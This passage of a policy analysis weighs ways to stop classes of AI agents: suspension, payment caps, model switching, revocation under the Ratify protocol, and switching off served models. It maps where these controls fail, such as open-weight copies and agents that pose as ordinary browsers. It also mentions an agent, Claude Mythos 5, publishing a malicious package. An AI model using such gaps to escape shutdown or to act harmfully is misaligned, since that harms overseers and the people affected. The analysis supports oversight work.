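Some companies cannot choose a smaller class. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products and found that on some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment.

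**Suspension.** If the developer can lift a suspension as soon as it has repaired the fault, each hour saved is worth about $400,000 to the harmless agents. But the developer might lift it too early under pressure from customers, as DigiCert's customers pressed for delays. Any harmful agents still in the class would then resume doing up to $300,000 of damage an hour.

**Limits on what agents may do.** A bank could let the class keep reading account balances but block its payments. If a harmless agent lost only 20 cents an hour without payments, the total loss would fall from $4 million to $400,000. A payment cap of $50 an hour per agent would be even less restrictive. Many ordinary purchases could continue, and the 60 harmful agents could steal at most $3,000 an hour in total. But the banks would have to recognise the class and might need staff to approve larger payments. If each bank applied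 its own cap, an agent with access to five banks could steal five times as much.

Blocking all changes, such as editing files or sending messages, would cost more. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,436 tools that agents can use, found that tools for changing things rose from 27% of downloads to 65% in the 16 months to February 2026. If losses were proportional to that share of downloads, harmless agents would lose $1.30 an hour, or $2.6 million in total. This estimate is rough because downloads do not measure how often agents use a tool or what the work is worth.

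Such a block is also difficult to enforce. Half of the downloads were of general-purpose tools, and 94% of those were of tools that could both read and change things. An agent can use a web browser to read a shop's prices or to place an order, for example, so the shop would have to separate the two. A block on changes would not stop an agent from reading confidential data and passing it on through another service.

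If the 200,000 agents could switch to v1 within an hour, the loss would fall to about $400,000. Many operators may already have software that can change models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume users of its gateway, which passes requests to models from many developers, use more than 30 models on average. But they may use different models for different jobs, so one model cannot necessarily replace another.

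The developer would need verifiers to accept the v1 issuer in advance and enough servers to run 600,000 agents on v1 instead of 400,000. If the thefts came from an operator's malicious instructions, they might continue after the move to v1.

A 15-minute rehearsal that revoked v2 on P would cost about $100,000. If it revealed problems that would have added two hours to a real shutdown, it would save $800,000 in that shutdown. It would therefore pay for itself if the chance of needing the procedure were at least one in eight. A cautious developer would leave out the hospital agents, but their recovery would then remain untested.

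### Ratify's objection to a single command

Ratify, a protocol in which a person or company signs certificates that delegate authority to agents, deliberately has no command to revoke every certificate an issuer has signed. Ratify's *Revocation* explains that one mistake with such a command could stop 10,000 customers' agents. An issuer who wants to revoke every certificate must list them individually.

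A program could produce that list in seconds, so the policy need not delay an emergency revocation much. It also lets a second person inspect the list before it is published and notice, for example, that it contains 600,000 certificates instead of 200,000. If the inspection took 10 minutes, the harmful agents in the example would do another $50,000 of damage.

The danger Ratify describes is real. Revoking v2 on P by mistake would cost $4 million and prevent nothing, which would cancel the gains from two correct revocations. But most of that loss comes from the 10 hours it takes to restore the agents. If the developer suspended them instead and lifted the suspension after 15 minutes, the mistake would cost about $100,000. The objection is therefore much stronger against permanent revocation than against a suspension the issuer can quickly undo.

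Ratify still allows some class revocation. As in APKI, revoking one agent's certificate also disables every agent below it, so a developer that arranged 10,000 agents under one parent could stop them all with one entry.

Because Ratify's checks fail closed, an outage of the server that holds the revocation list could also stop all the agents, even if no one ordered it. Ratify recommends that services reached through an API refresh their lists every minute and refuse agents if the latest list is more than five minutes old.

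### How many agents use the same model

The size of a class based on a model depends on how many agents use that model. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agent products they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families at the end of 2025. They warned that this shared dependence could create single points of failure.

The pattern was different later in 2026 among software developers who reach models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter reports that DeepSeek received 31.8% of requests in the week beginning 2 November, compared with 19.3% for OpenAI and 5.8% for Anthropic. Agents probably accounted for most of the activity. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that accounts OpenRouter classed as agents produced 76% of October's tokens, the small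 pieces of text that models process, up from 8% a year earlier.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 release processed 55.4 trillion tokens in one week in November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a total of 210 trillion for the week ending 22 November. If the two weeks were similar, this release handled about a quarter of the traffic. An earlier release of V4.1 Flash handled another 17.5 trillion, so a fault in both would affect about a third. Before banning "V4.1 Flash", a verifier would have to decide whether the ban covered one release or both.

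These shares differ on other platforms. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports that Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. OpenRouter's shares are based on requests and Vercel's on tokens, and neither includes people using a developer's own product directly. No source gives the share of all agents that would stop if one model version became unavailable.

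The classes also change quickly. Vercel reports that 81% of July's tokens went to models its gateway did not offer six months earlier. A verifier that accepted only listed versions would have to update its list constantly or refuse many new agents.

Popularity alone does not make a model a worse candidate for revocation, because if a fault affects the same share of its agents, doubling their number doubles both the harm revocation prevents and the loss it causes. But popularity can slow recovery, because all the stopped agents need a replacement model at once. If a quarter of a gateway's traffic moved to other models within an hour, the servers running those models could be overloaded, and agents that had never used the faulty model could fail too.

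### Switching off the model instead

A developer can stop serving a model that runs only on its own servers. This would halt all 600,000 agents on v2 at their next call to the model, regardless of which issuers they used or whether any verifier checked their credentials. Unlike revocation, it could also have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package.

If the developer stopped serving v2, it would also cut off people using the model for ordinary conversation, and agents could stop halfway through a task. After a revocation, an agent can still record what it has finished or ask a person for help. The developer could reduce the loss by refusing only certain customers' accounts, if it knew which ones. Any other companies hosting v2 would have to stop serving it too.

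An agent that loses one model may switch to another. Nine of the products Staufer and colleagues studied explicitly let users choose models from different developers. Switching solves the problem if the fault is in v2, but a malicious operator could continue with a different model and the same credentials, so revoking the credentials would work better in that case.

Companies can now cut off their own agents in a similar way. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike released a kill switch that blocks an agent's access to its models through the company's AI gateway. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls covering identities, apps and browsers were still in development. An agent that could reach a model without the gateway would presumably keep running.

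Neither method reliably reaches every agent. The result depends on where the model runs and how the agent logs in:

| | Agent must present its own credential | Agent uses a person's login |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs only on the developer's servers | Either method can stop it | Switching off the model can stop it |
| Operator runs a copy of an open-weight model | Revocation can stop it at verifiers that check | Neither method stops it |

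Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot switch off every copy. Revocation still depends on the issuer's cooperation and, for a ban on one version, a truthful model label.

Much of the traffic in the figures above goes to such models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts their share on OpenRouter at 69.1% in mid-2026, counting only models named in the data, but notes that they were still a fraction of all AI use.

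These percentages do not measure how many agents are out of reach. A request sent through a gateway normally goes to a company that hosts the model, and that company could stop serving the model. But several companies may host the same model, and each would have to agree. The percentages also exclude copies that operators run on their own machines, which are the hardest to stop.

Agents that use a person's login avoid revocation because they appear to the service only as that person's account. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products, six of which identified themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and used home or local internet addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

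A bank that recognised such an agent could cancel the login, but the customer would lose access too. It could instead require a fingerprint or a code from the customer's phone for each payment. That would stop an agent from paying unnoticed, but every customer would have to confirm payments this way, including those who have never used an agent.
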